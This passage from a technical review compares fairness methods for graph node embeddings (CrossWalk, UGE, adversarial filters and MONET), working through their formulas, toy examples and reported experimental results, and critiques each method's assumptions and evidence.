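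The difference appears in the variant network, where half of each group has no friends in the other group. For someone in this isolated half, $\alpha$ has no effect, because the walk can only choose among same-group friends. But those friends are no longer equally likely to be chosen. Suppose 6 of this person's 10 friends are also isolated and 4 belong to the mixed half. Each mixed person then has 4 isolated friends, 2 mixed friends in their own group and 4 friends in the other group.

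An ordinary walk from an isolated person cannot be in the other group after one step. It is there with probability 0.16 after two steps, 0.22 after three and 0.29 after four. Adding these probabilities and dividing by five, the number of nodes in the walk, gives a closeness of 0.136. The same calculation for a mixed person gives 0.306. With $p=2$, each mixed friend therefore has $(0.306/0.136)^2\approx5.1$ times the weight of each isolated friend.

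| Walk starting from an isolated person | Ordinary walk | Fairwalk | CrossWalk, $p=1$ | CrossWalk, $p=2$ | CrossWalk, $p=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step to each of 6 isolated friends | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Step to each of 4 mixed friends | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.193 | 0.236 |
| Step to any mixed friend | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross at the second step ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

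Compared with Fairwalk, CrossWalk with $p=2$ nearly doubles the chance that an isolated person's walk reaches the other group in two steps. But walks rarely visit isolated people. A mixed person's walk steps to each isolated friend with probability 0.035, so in the long run a mixed person receives about 5.5 times as many visits as an isolated one, compared with 1.2 times under Fairwalk. Walks still start from every node, so isolated people remain in the training data, but they seldom appear in anyone else's context.

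CrossWalk also depends on the short walks reaching a boundary. With walks of five nodes, anyone more than four friendships away from the nearest outsider has a closeness of zero. If all of a person's friends have a closeness of zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the program needs another rule for choosing the next step from that person. Longer walks make this less likely, but they make it harder to distinguish people near the boundary from people far from it.

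### The CrossWalk experiments

Khajehnejad and colleagues measured disparity, which they define as the variance of an algorithm's performance across groups. With two groups this is a quarter of the squared gap, so accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent give a disparity of 25. They used two real networks and two synthetic ones:

- *Rice-Facebook* contains friendships between students at Rice University, with age as the sensitive attribute. The researchers compared 344 students aged 20 with 97 aged 18 or 19.
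- *Twitter* contains 3,560 users: 2,598 politically neutral, 782 liberal and 180 conservative.
- The *two-group synthetic network* has 350 and 150 nodes. Any two nodes have a link with probability 0.025 if they are in the same group and 0.001 if they are not.
- The *three-group synthetic network* has 300, 125 and 75 nodes and similarly sparse links between groups.

The synthetic networks suit CrossWalk well. In the two-group network, about 86 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one are expected to have no neighbour in the other group, so Fairwalk has no effect on the majority of nodes.

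The main task was influence maximization, choosing a few people to receive a message first so that it spreads as far as possible. The researchers divided the embedding into 40 clusters and chose the most central person in each. They then simulated the spread on the original network, where each newly informed person had one chance to inform each friend, with probability 0.01 in the real networks and 0.03 in the synthetic ones. Performance is the share of each group that the message reaches, so low disparity corresponds closely to demographic parity.

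CrossWalk reduced disparity much more than Fairwalk on Rice-Facebook and the two-group synthetic network, while the message reached only slightly fewer people in total. It also outperformed an adversarial method on these networks. On Twitter, Fairwalk made disparity worse than ordinary DeepWalk, while CrossWalk reduced disparity and increased total reach. *CrossWalk* reports these results as bar charts without printed values, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to determine.

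For node classification, the researchers predicted which college each Rice student belonged to. They trained on half the students, tested on the other half and averaged the results of 200 runs. CrossWalk again had lower disparity than Fairwalk. For link prediction, they trained a logistic regression on the squared differences between two nodes' vectors and compared its accuracy across three types of link on Rice-Facebook and six on Twitter. Disparity fell, and they describe the decrease in accuracy as slight.

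The link prediction result is the least convincing. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe low disparity as a form of demographic parity, but their test measures only whether the classifier is equally accurate for all types, because it balances linked and unlinked pairs within each type. A perfect predictor of the example network would have zero disparity on this test but still violate demographic parity. A recommender could therefore do well on the test without suggesting any more links between groups.

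The test is also small. The Twitter network has only 74 links between conservatives, and the researchers held out 10 per cent of each type, so the test for this type has about seven linked and seven unlinked pairs. An accuracy of 70 per cent on 14 pairs has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and errors of this size inflate a variance computed over only six types. *[Re] CrossWalk*, an attempt to reproduce the experiments, confirmed the reduction in disparity for node classification and influence maximization but not for link prediction.

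A further problem is that $\alpha$ can make crossing less likely. It sets the chance of leaving the group to a fixed value, whatever that chance was before. Khajehnejad and colleagues point this out in an appendix: if a share $\beta$ of a node's neighbours belong to other groups, any $\alpha$ below $\beta$ reduces crossing. Their own setting of 0.5 does this, on average, to the smallest group in each of the real networks. The link counts they report imply the following averages:

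| Group | Share of friendships with other groups | Chance of leaving with $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, aged 20 | 11% | 50% |
| Rice, aged 18 or 19 | 63% | 50% |
| Twitter, neutral | 20% | 50% |
| Twitter, liberal | 45% | 50% |
| Twitter, conservative | 76% | 50% |

Members of small groups often have many friends outside the group because outsiders outnumber members. Compared with an ordinary random walk, CrossWalk with this setting leaves the largest group far more often but stays inside the smallest group more often. This may well help minorities, who appear more often in other people's contexts, but it differs from the usual description of CrossWalk as pushing all walks across group boundaries.

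### UGE and the network without bias

UGE starts from a model of how links arise, which Wang and colleagues adapt in *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* from earlier work on network formation. In this model, each pair of nodes first has some probability $P_{uv}$ of being linked, which depends on structural properties such as how many links nodes have, and not on anyone's attributes. People's attributes then redirect some of the links. For a pair with attributes $a_u$ and $a_v$, the probability of seeing a link becomes

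$$P_{uv}\,R(a_u,a_v),\qquad R(a_u,a_v)=\frac{\text{share of all links that join } a_u \text{ and } a_v}{\text{share of all pairs that join } a_u \text{ and } a_v}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that people with these attributes are linked more often than chance would suggest. The hypothetical bias-free network uses the same $P_{uv}$ but a ratio $\tilde R$ that depends only on the non-sensitive attributes $\tilde a_u$ and $\tilde a_v$. UGE does not construct this network. It multiplies the training loss of every observed link by

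$$\frac{\tilde R(\tilde a_u,\tilde a_v)}{R(a_u,a_v)}.$$

A link appears in the observed network with probability $P_{uv}R$, so after weighting it contributes $P_{uv}\tilde R$ on average, the same as in the bias-free network. This is importance sampling, and Wang and colleagues call the resulting method UGE-W.

In the example network, 80 per cent of links are within groups, but only about half of all pairs are. If there are no other attributes, $\tilde R$ is 1. A same-group link has $R=0.8/0.5=1.6$ and a weight of 0.625, and a cross-group link has $R=0.4$ and a weight of 2.5. The 800 same-group links then have a total weight of 500, as do the 200 cross-group links. Each cross-group link has four times the weight of a same-group link, the same ratio as between Fairwalk's step probabilities.

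UGE and Fairwalk give different results when groups differ in size. In the earlier example, a person has 30 male and 10 female friends. If three quarters of the network are men and people choose friends regardless of gender, every ratio is 1 and UGE leaves the edge weights unchanged, while Fairwalk triples the weight of each woman relative to each man. UGE aims for equal link density between groups, as demographic parity requires, rather than equal shares for each group.

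However, UGE-W does not help with isolated neighbourhoods. The variant network has the same totals of same-group and cross-group links as before, so the weights are also the same. An isolated person's 10 links each have a weight of 0.625 and still lead only to their own group. A mixed person's 4 cross-group links now carry 73 per cent of their total link weight, up from 40 per cent. The network as a whole is evenly balanced only because the mixed half's excess of cross-group weight offsets the isolated half's lack of it.

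### When the model of links is wrong

The variant network violates UGE's main assumption, that an attribute changes link probabilities by the same factor for every pair of nodes with the same combination of values. In reality, some people befriend only members of their own group while others hardly notice group membership, so a single factor corrects for the average effect but is wrong for most individuals.

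Nobody can observe the bias-free network, so to estimate $\tilde R$, Wang and colleagues also assume that sensitive attributes affect only who links to whom, not how many links there are for each combination of non-sensitive attributes. If occupation is a non-sensitive attribute, for example, the number of links between nurses must be the same with or without the influence of gender. This is doubtful if most nurses are women and women tend to befriend women.

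The mistake can weaken UGE-W's correction or remove it entirely. Suppose each of the two groups in the example network lives in its own neighbourhood, and the analyst treats neighbourhood as non-sensitive. Neighbourhood then carries the same information as group, so $\tilde R=R$, every weight is 1 and UGE-W makes no correction. If only nine people in ten, chosen at random, live in their group's neighbourhood and friendships depend only on group, the weights reduce the same-group share of links from 80 per cent to 62 instead of to 50.

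Leaving neighbourhood out avoids this problem, but UGE-W then treats every difference in link density between groups as bias, including any that arises because people befriend those who live nearby. Researchers cannot tell from the links alone whether bias or proximity explains a difference, because both produce the same links.

Even if both assumptions hold, the proof guarantees only that the weighted loss has the right average for any fixed set of vectors. But training fits the vectors to the links of one observed network, and weighting does not change which links that network contains. An embedding can still encode that most people have many friends in one group and few in the other.

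### UGE with a penalty, and what the experiments found

Wang and colleagues also propose UGE-R, which leaves the edges alone and adds a penalty to the training loss. Let $Q_{a}$ be the average predicted score of all pairs with a given combination of attributes, and $Q_{\tilde a}$ the average when pairs are grouped only by their non-sensitive attributes. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{u,v}\big|\,Q_{a_{uv}}-Q_{\tilde a_{uv}}\,\big|,$$

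where $\lambda$ sets its strength. With no non-sensitive attributes, $Q_{\tilde a}$ is the average over all pairs, and the penalty is zero only when every combination of groups has the same average score. UGE-R is then a direct penalty for violating demographic parity. If scores are dot products, equal averages also force the two groups' average vectors to coincide, as the identity in the first section implies. That leaves a linear probe little to use, though a probe with curved boundaries could still separate groups whose vectors are spread out differently.

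UGE-C combines the weights and the penalty. The researchers tested all three versions on MovieLens and on two samples of Pokec, each with about 67,000 users. They measured bias with a logistic regression probe. To measure usefulness, they ranked 100 candidates for each user and calculated NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when real neighbours appear nearer the top of the first ten. The table shows results for node2vec on the Pokec-z sample, with separate embeddings for region and gender.

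| Method | Region: probe accuracy | Region: NDCG@10 | Gender: probe accuracy | Gender: NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 84.2% | 0.549 | 52.5% | 0.549 |
| Fairwalk | 84.6% | 0.512 | 53.5% | 0.512 |
| UGE-W (weights) | 80.1% | 0.482 | 51.7% | 0.543 |
| UGE-R (penalty) | 64.9% | 0.535 | 49.5% | 0.546 |
| UGE-C (both) | 63.7% | 0.451 | 49.8% | 0.521 |
| Random vectors | 49.7% | 0.057 | 49.2% | 0.057 |

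For node2vec, nearly all the improvement comes from the penalty. UGE-R hid both attributes, as well as age, better than UGE-W did, and it also ranked links better. Adding the weights to the penalty lowered the probe's accuracy on region by only another 1.2 percentage points, while the ranking score fell from 0.535 to 0.451. UGE's assumptions are also hardest to defend for region, since people in the same region have more opportunity to meet. This may explain why removing region reduced ranking quality so much more than removing gender, which was barely detectable in the original vectors.

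The weights worked better with GCN, a neural network that computes a node's vector from those of its neighbours. With GCN, UGE-W reduced the probe's accuracy on region from 74.5 to 58.0 per cent and lowered the ranking score only from 0.387 to 0.380. UGE-C reduced the probe's accuracy to 49.5 per cent, about chance, with a ranking score of 0.339. UGE did less well with a simplified version of GCN, where UGE-W made gender slightly easier to predict and adversarial training hid both gender and region a little better than any version of UGE, though its rankings were worse.

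On the other Pokec sample, *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* also measured fairness in the scores. UGE came closer to demographic parity and equal opportunity than Fairwalk and adversarial training did, except on equal opportunity for age, where all methods performed similarly. The parity result is expected for UGE-R and UGE-C because they are trained to minimize almost the same quantity.

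In the comparison with Fairwalk, Wang and colleagues limited node2vec's walks to one step so that it learned directly from links, but Rahman and colleagues designed Fairwalk for long walks. The Fairwalk row therefore gives little evidence of how the method performs when used as intended.

### What the analyst has to supply

Both methods need the sensitive attribute of every node, and errors in these labels lead to wrong weights. They also require different kinds of judgement.

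CrossWalk users must set $\alpha$, $p$, and the length and number of the short walks. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend a larger $\alpha$ when groups have many links between them and a larger $p$ when most nodes are far from a boundary. In their tests on synthetic networks, $p$ had to exceed 2 for a considerable improvement, and raising it could not make up for an $\alpha$ that was too small. This advice helps but does not give specific values, and Vetter, Forth and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Through Controlled (Un)Awareness in Node Embeddings*, criticise the lack of clear guidelines. *Reproducibility study of the Fairness-enhanced Node Representation Learning*, which also found lower disparity with CrossWalk, adds that the original paper leaves key settings unstated.

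In the published experiments on Rice-Facebook, the researchers used $p=4$ for influence maximization, $p=2$ for link prediction and $p=1$ for node classification, so $p$ may need tuning for each task. A service that wants one embedding for several tasks would have to choose a single value, and the experiments do not measure how much fairness that would lose.

UGE-W has no such parameters, and UGE-R adds only $\lambda$, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.5 after trying ten values between 0.1 and 1.9. The ratios come from simple counts, which become unreliable as attributes multiply. The 294 combinations of gender, age and occupation in MovieLens would produce 43,365 types of pair in a social network, many of them with few links or none. Wang and colleagues suggest assuming that the attributes are independent. The analyst can then estimate a ratio for each sensitive attribute separately and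 multiply them, and non-sensitive attributes drop out of the calculation. The assumption makes the estimates more stable, but the analyst can no longer separate the influence of gender from that of occupation, or of region from that of distance.

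## Adversarial filters: training embeddings to hide sensitive attributes

Fairwalk and UGE's edge weights change the data an embedding learns from, but on Pokec a probe could still predict users' region from the resulting vectors. In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) instead trained the embeddings to hide the attribute. Their method passes each vector through small neural networks, called filters, and trains the filters against classifiers that predict the sensitive attribute. Later papers call the method CFC.

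### A button to ignore gender

Bose and Hamilton imagine a film service with a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". They assume that a user who presses it expects the same recommendations regardless of gender, and they translate this into a statistical condition: the score of every pair that includes the user must be independent of the user's gender. A service cannot enforce this separately for millions of possible pairs, so they apply the condition to the vector. If scores depend on user $u$ only through the vector $z_u$, it is enough that

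$$I(z_u;a_u)=0,$$

where $a_u$ is the attribute and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, and then no classifier, however powerful, can predict the attribute better than by guessing.

This is a stronger condition than many users might have in mind. A service that never used gender could give a man and a woman with identical ratings the same recommendations, but women as a group would still see different films from men if their ratings differed on average. Independence means removing those differences too, so the method needs data on users' gender during training to compensate for it. In Bose and Hamilton's film experiment, every user has their own trainable vector, and a man and a woman with identical ratings can end up with different vectors. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026),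 in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, note the same effect in medicine, where giving two groups the same distribution can require a model to treat similar patients differently.

### Filters, masks and discriminators

Users may want the service to ignore different attributes. With ten attributes there are 1,023 possible requests, too many to train an embedding for each. Bose and Hamilton instead train one filter $f_k$ for each attribute $k$, a two-layer neural network that turns a vector into another of the same length. For a user who chooses the set of attributes $S$, the program averages the outputs of the chosen filters:

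$$z_u(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}f_k(x_u),$$

where $x_u$ is the user's unfiltered vector.

Averaging the filters' outputs does not by itself hide the attributes. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is +1 for younger users and −1 for older ones. A perfect gender filter sets the first number to zero and leaves the second alone, while a perfect age filter does the reverse. For a younger woman, the average of the two outputs is (0.5, 0.5). Both numbers are halved, but their signs still reveal her gender and age.

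Training therefore has to include combinations of filters. At each step the program draws a random mask, which includes each attribute with probability 0.5, and averages the filters for the included attributes. For each of these attributes, a classifier called a discriminator predicts the user's value from the averaged vector. If the age filter lets gender through, the gender discriminator can detect it in the average, and the resulting penalty changes the age filter as well as the gender filter. The loss for one link is

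$$L=L_{\text{edge}}+\lambda\sum_{k\in S}\log D_k\big(z_u(S),a_u^k\big).$$

$L_{\text{edge}}$ is the ordinary loss for link prediction, and $D_k$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the user's true value $a_u^k$. (The formula in the paper sums the logarithms for all possible values. Training a discriminator on that sum would make its output independent of the vectors, so the version here uses only the true value.) The second term is highest when the discriminators assign high probability to the true values, so reducing the loss makes the attributes harder to predict from the vectors. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and Bose and Hamilton generally use 1,000.

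Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the embedding and filters to reduce the loss, and the second adjusts the discriminators to predict the attributes better. Each update leaves the other components fixed. The program makes five discriminator updates for every embedding update, which Bose and Hamilton found necessary for a useful training signal.

If this training succeeds for every combination, the filters must remove more than users ask for. If the gender filter alone hides gender, its average output is the same for women and men. If averaging the outputs of the gender and age filters also hides gender, the age filter's average output must be the same for women and men too. The same reasoning applies to every pair of attributes, so each filter must remove the differences between group averages for all of them. A user who asks the service to ignore only age therefore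 also loses information related to gender, which could make recommendations less accurate without the user knowing why.

### From independent vectors to demographic parity

As the first section noted, vectors with the same distribution in every group lead to demographic parity. The argument needs three conditions:

1. The score of a pair depends only on the two vectors.
2. The program filters the vectors at both ends of the pair, or the node at the other end has no sensitive attribute.
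3. The average covers all pairs between two groups, so that the two vectors are independent draws from those groups.

The average score for groups $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\delta_{ab}=\iint s(x,y)\,p(x\mid a)\,p(y\mid b)\,dx\,dy,$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the score of a pair with vectors $x$ and $y$. Independence means that $p(x\mid a)=p(x)$ and $p(y\mid b)=p(y)$, so the integral has the same value for every combination of groups. The argument covers the whole distribution of scores as well as their average. Parity therefore also holds if a service recommends every pair above a fixed cut-off.

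On MovieLens, filtering the viewers' embeddings is enough because films have no gender. On a social network, both ends of an edge are people, so a filter that only some users turn on does not satisfy the second condition. If only $u$'s vector is independent of group, the average score no longer depends on $u$'s group, but it can still depend on the other person's. The service could then recommend men more often than women to everybody.

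Services that choose candidates from the network, for example by considering only friends of friends, violate the third condition. In the example network, 64 per cent of the two-step paths from a person to somebody else end in the person's own group. Most candidates would therefore come from that group even if the vectors were independent of group membership.

### What does not follow

Independent vectors do not guarantee equal opportunity, because linked pairs are not independent draws. In the example network, each group of 100 could be divided among the same ten hobbies, with ten people per hobby. Everyone's 8 same-group friends would share their hobby, while their 2 cross-group friendships would be unrelated to hobbies. The vectors would encode only the hobby, and the program would score a pair 1 if the hobbies match and 0 if they do not.

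Each hobby is equally common in both groups, so a probe cannot predict a person's group from the vector. Parity also holds, because same-group and cross-group pairs both have an average score of 0.1 if nodes may pair with themselves, as before. But equal opportunity fails by 0.9, because every pair of same-group friends scores 1, while only about one in ten pairs of cross-group friends does.

Parikh and colleagues found a similar conflict in ordinary classification, where the outcome belongs to one person instead of a pair. Using Dutch census data in which they had widened the gap between two groups' outcome rates, they trained a model whose internal vectors contained almost no information about the group. The parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the AUC for the main task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Their method was not adversarial and removed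 more information than adversarial training usually does, so the result shows the effect of making the vectors nearly independent of the group.

They also cite a bound on the loss of accuracy. If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its error rates for two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true outcome rates. The same bound applies to same-group and cross-group pairs. In the earlier sample of 200 links and 200 random unlinked pairs from the example network, the link rates of same-group and cross-group pairs differ by 0.35, so the two error rates of any predictor that satisfies parity on this sample must add up to at least 0.35.

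An alternative is to require independence separately for each true outcome, which Parikh and colleagues show leads to equalized odds. On the Dutch data, this requirement reduced the odds gap to 0.03 and kept the AUC at 0.89, with a parity gap of 0.27. Bose and Hamilton's filters cannot do this for links because each filter takes only one person's vector as input, while the outcome depends on two people. A discriminator would need pairs of vectors as input.

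Hiding each attribute separately also does not protect groups defined by a combination of attributes, a limit that Bose and Hamilton mention in a footnote. Suppose a network has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and each user's embedding is 1 for younger men and older women and 0 for everyone else. Half the women and half the men have a 1, as do half the younger and half the older users, so the number is independent of gender and of age. A recommender could still use it to favour younger men over younger women. A discriminator for every combination would detect this, but MovieLens-1M has only 6,040 users for its 294 combinations, an average of about 20 each.

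### The three experiments

Bose and Hamilton tested the filters on film ratings, a knowledge graph and Reddit comments. For each attribute, they used a new neural network with the same architecture as the discriminator as the probe. They also compared their jointly trained filters with separate adversarial models, each trained to hide only one attribute.

| Attribute the probe predicts | No adversary | Separate adversary | Joint filters | Guessing |
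|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, gender (AUC) | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| MovieLens-1M, age bracket (share correct) | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| MovieLens-1M, occupation (share correct) | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| Freebase, first label (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| Freebase, second label (AUC) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Freebase, third label (AUC) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

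For age and occupation, "guessing" means always choosing the most common value.

On MovieLens-1M, which has about a million ratings, the joint filters reduced the AUC for gender almost to chance. The root mean square error of the predicted ratings rose by 17 per cent, from 0.865 to 1.01. Bose and Hamilton describe the increase on MovieLens and Reddit as roughly 10 per cent, which is too low for MovieLens.

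The age results are weak evidence that the filters hid age. The probe predicted the correct age bracket for 31.3 per cent of users, but always choosing the most common bracket would have been correct for 36.7 per cent. Scoring below this baseline suggests that the probe was poorly trained, so a better one might have found more. Occupation was hardly predictable even without filters, so gender is the clearest test of the three.

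Training against age alone also reduced the AUC for gender, from 0.712 to 0.541. Bose and Hamilton attribute such effects to correlations between the attributes. This is plausible, but a strong penalty may also remove much information unrelated to age.

They also tested the predictions for parity between women and men. For each film they calculated the absolute difference between the average ratings predicted for the two groups, then averaged over all films, so a film rated too high for women could not offset one rated too high for men. The average difference fell sharply with both kinds of adversarial training, and further with the joint filters. Some of the fall may come from predictions varying less between users in general, which would also fit the larger rating error.

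The second experiment used Freebase15k-237, a collection of 168,618 facts linking 14,940 entities. It treated the three most common type labels, such as whether an entity is an award nominee, as artificial sensitive attributes. The filters did not remove them. Classifiers could still predict the labels with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.81, and the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. Bose and Hamilton attribute this to the close relationship between these labels and the facts the model has to predict.

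That explains why the labels were hard to hide, but the separate adversaries hid almost as much, with an average rank of 320. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came with joint training. We would expect this if each filter has to remove information about all three labels, though the experiment does not establish the cause.

The Reddit network linked about 366,000 users to the communities, or subreddits, where they had commented in November 2017. Reddit has no public user attributes, so Bose and Hamilton chose ten popular communities and treated whether a user had commented in each one as a sensitive attribute. Each attribute is therefore also a link in the network, and the program could not predict that link from a user vector that was fully independent of the attribute. Losing these predictions barely affects overall accuracy, because only ten of the network's roughly 18,000 communities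 are treated as sensitive. Joint filters hid the attributes less well than separate adversaries, the opposite of the result on MovieLens.

Bose and Hamilton also used Reddit to test attribute combinations left out of training. They held out a tenth of the combinations, and the probe's AUC was only 0.025 higher on these. In a further test with 20, 30, 40 and 50 attributes, the AUC on unseen combinations was 0.569, 0.569, 0.556 and 0.519 respectively.

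These results are encouraging, but random masks poorly represent what users would choose. A mask contains half the attributes on average. With ten attributes, about one mask in a hundred contains exactly one attribute, and with 50, only about two in a billion contain five or fewer. Most users would probably choose to hide one or two attributes, and a model with 50 attributes would almost never have trained on such a request. Bose and Hamilton mention that a service could draw masks from a distribution suited to its application, which would help if the service knew its users' preferences.

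### What the guarantee requires

Bose and Hamilton support the method with a theorem adapted from work on generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier in a similar way. The mutual information between vector and attribute approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows without limit, provided that the networks have enough capacity and the discriminator always reaches its optimum. The following inequality shows why the discriminator matters so much:

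$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(z,a)\big]\;\le\; I(z;a)-H(a).$$

The left side is the average of the penalty term. Training cannot change $H(a)$, the uncertainty about the attribute before one sees the vector. The two sides are equal only if the discriminator gives the exact probability of each attribute value. In that case, reducing the penalty reduces the mutual information. With any weaker discriminator, the left side is smaller, and training can reduce it further while the mutual information stays the same. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the mutual information.

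The formula also suggests why training can be unstable. The penalty keeps falling as the discriminator goes from guessing to being confidently wrong. But a classifier that is always wrong about a two-valued attribute reveals as much as one that is always right, because its answers can be reversed. The next discriminator updates reverse them, the embedding then has to change again, and the cycle can repeat.

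Bose and Hamilton point out that, even with a perfect discriminator, an unlimited penalty has a useless solution in which every user gets the same vector. A finite penalty leads to a compromise between accuracy and concealment, and the theorem then no longer guarantees independence.

*Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* raises the related objection that adversarial penalties are "only a necessary condition" for unbiased embeddings, and points out that random vectors satisfy them too. The first claim is right, because unbiased vectors must defeat the discriminator, but vectors that defeat one discriminator may still be biased. Random vectors are not an example of such hidden bias, since they are independent of the attribute, which is how the paper defines an unbiased embedding. They show that an unbiased embedding can be worthless, so a low probe score means little unless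 the vectors also predict links well.

### New probes after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether a model still encodes a sensitive attribute when its adversary can no longer predict it. They trained a model to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which they inferred from dialect. By the end of training, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They then froze the model and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It was correct 56.0 per cent of the time, and 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary the figure had been 64.5 per cent, so adversarial training had removed only some of the information.

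Whatever its size, the new classifier has an advantage over the adversary because it learns from fixed vectors, while the adversary learns from vectors that change throughout training. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, stronger penalties and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed the attributes completely. With the strongest penalties, the main task became extremely unstable and its accuracy never exceeded 50 per cent.

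More recent work has found the same problem with other kinds of data. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a simple logistic regression could still recover considerable information about the attributes after adversarial training, though less than before. When Parikh and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays with an adversary, their probe still predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 after ordinary training. They also found that results varied with the type of probe.

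The clearest evidence for node embeddings comes from Pokec. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* applied the filters to several embedding methods and used logistic regression as the probe. With a graph attention network, which computes a node's vector from a weighted combination of its neighbours' vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.0 to 72.2 per cent on region and from 62.3 to 58.4 per cent on gender. With node2vec on the other Pokec sample, accuracy on region fell only from 86.9 to 84.2 per cent. Random vectors gave about 50 per cent in every case.

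Even a probe as weak as logistic regression detected these failures to hide the attributes. But the researchers chose the strength of the penalty with the embeddings' usefulness in mind, and the filters had to hide gender, region and age together, while UGE hid one attribute at a time. A stronger penalty might have hidden more while making the embeddings less useful.

Adversarial training does not always leave this much sensitive information in the embeddings. Bose and Hamilton also tested with a new probe, and it predicted gender at close to chance. *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) uses a different adversarial method on MovieLens-1M and also reports strong protection against attribute inference with only minor losses in accuracy.

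The same paper considers an attacker who looks at a person's neighbours instead of the person's own vector. This matters when only some people press the button that filters their vectors. Suppose only one person in the example network does. Their own vector may reveal nothing, but anyone who knows their ten friends can infer those friends' groups from their unfiltered vectors. Eight of the ten belong to the person's own group, so guessing the majority group is always right. The filters can make a person's recommendations independent of gender, but they do not hide gender from someone who can see the network.

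### How unstable are the results?

Complaints about unstable adversarial training are common outside network research. *BLIND* (2022), on removing bias from language models, describes an early attempt as "highly unstable and impractical". It is harder to tell how far this applies to Bose and Hamilton's filters, because their tables give single figures without any measure of spread.

*FAROS* (Badaoui, Kharouiche and colleagues, 2025) reports widely varying results for an adversarial method other than the filters, a penalty from Enyan Dai and Suhang Wang's *Say No to the Discrimination* (2020). Dai and Wang's method trains a node classifier and uses a second network to estimate missing sensitive attributes. On Cora, its AUC for link prediction was 83.7 with a standard deviation of 5.6, and its parity gap was 16.4 percentage points with a standard deviation of 9.8.

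The spread is also a poor measure of training instability. Badaoui and colleagues trained each method on ten networks that a generative model produced to resemble Cora, so part of the variation comes from the networks. FairWire, a method without an adversary, varied about as much, with standard deviations of 7.0 for AUC and 7.6 for parity. These results do not show that adversarial training is less stable than the alternatives.

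In *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested Bose and Hamilton's approach on classifying people instead of predicting links. They used graph neural networks to predict the salaries of basketball players and the occupations of Pokec users. Filtering reduced accuracy considerably. Only filtering and a projection method based on MONET failed to achieve low gaps in both parity and equal opportunity. However, the filters were designed for link prediction and may perform worse on other tasks.

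Any difference in performance between the filters and another method may also come partly from the code that learns the embedding. *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (2021) uses the same dot-product score as the filters but implements it differently, and the two implementations perform differently even when the fairness penalty is zero.

### MONET: an exact guarantee for linear information

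Palowitch and Perozzi (2019), in *MONET*, offer a guarantee that does not depend on a discriminator, but it covers much less than independence. Their method learns two embeddings together, one for the sensitive attribute and one for the rest of the network's structure. Write $Z$ and $W$ for these embeddings, with one row per node. At every training step the program removes from each column of $W$ whatever part of it is a linear combination of the columns of $Z$:

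$$W^{\perp}=W-Q\,(Q^{\top}W),$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space as the columns of $Z$. The program applies the same projection to each update of $W$, and the result satisfies $Z^{\top}W^{\perp}=0$ exactly. If $Z$ has two dimensions for two groups, this normally forces the vectors of each group to add up to zero. Both groups then have the same average vector, and a logistic regression fitted to all the nodes can do no better than a constant guess.

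Equal group averages do not make embeddings independent of group membership, which is a limit of both MONET and UGE-R. Suppose the vectors are one-dimensional, with half of group A at +1 and half at −1, and half of group B at +3 and half at −3. Both averages are zero, but the distance from zero identifies the group perfectly. With dot-product scores, the average score is also zero for every combination of groups, which satisfies demographic parity. But pairs within A score at most 1, mixed pairs at most 3, and pairs within B as much as 9, so a service that recommends the highest-scoring pairs would recommend only pairs within B. Full independence, which the filters aim for but do not guarantee, would prevent this.

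Palowitch and Perozzi tested MONET on 1,107 American political blogs, about half of them liberal and half conservative. A linear support vector machine trained on MONET's vectors predicted affiliation no better than one trained on random vectors. One with curved boundaries did better than chance on every embedding, including MONET's, but it did worse on MONET's than on an adversarial version of the same base embedding. The adversary was a small two-layer network, so a stronger one might have hidden affiliation better.

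In a second experiment, on film recommendations, Palowitch and Perozzi used MONET to counter fake ratings intended to promote certain films. Fewer than one of the ten promoted films remained among the target film's 20 nearest neighbours, compared with seven or eight under a simpler correction. MONET's rankings were about as accurate as DeepWalk's but less accurate than those of the simpler correction. Weakening the projection improved accuracy but left more of the promoted films among the neighbours. The projection increased training time by about a quarter.

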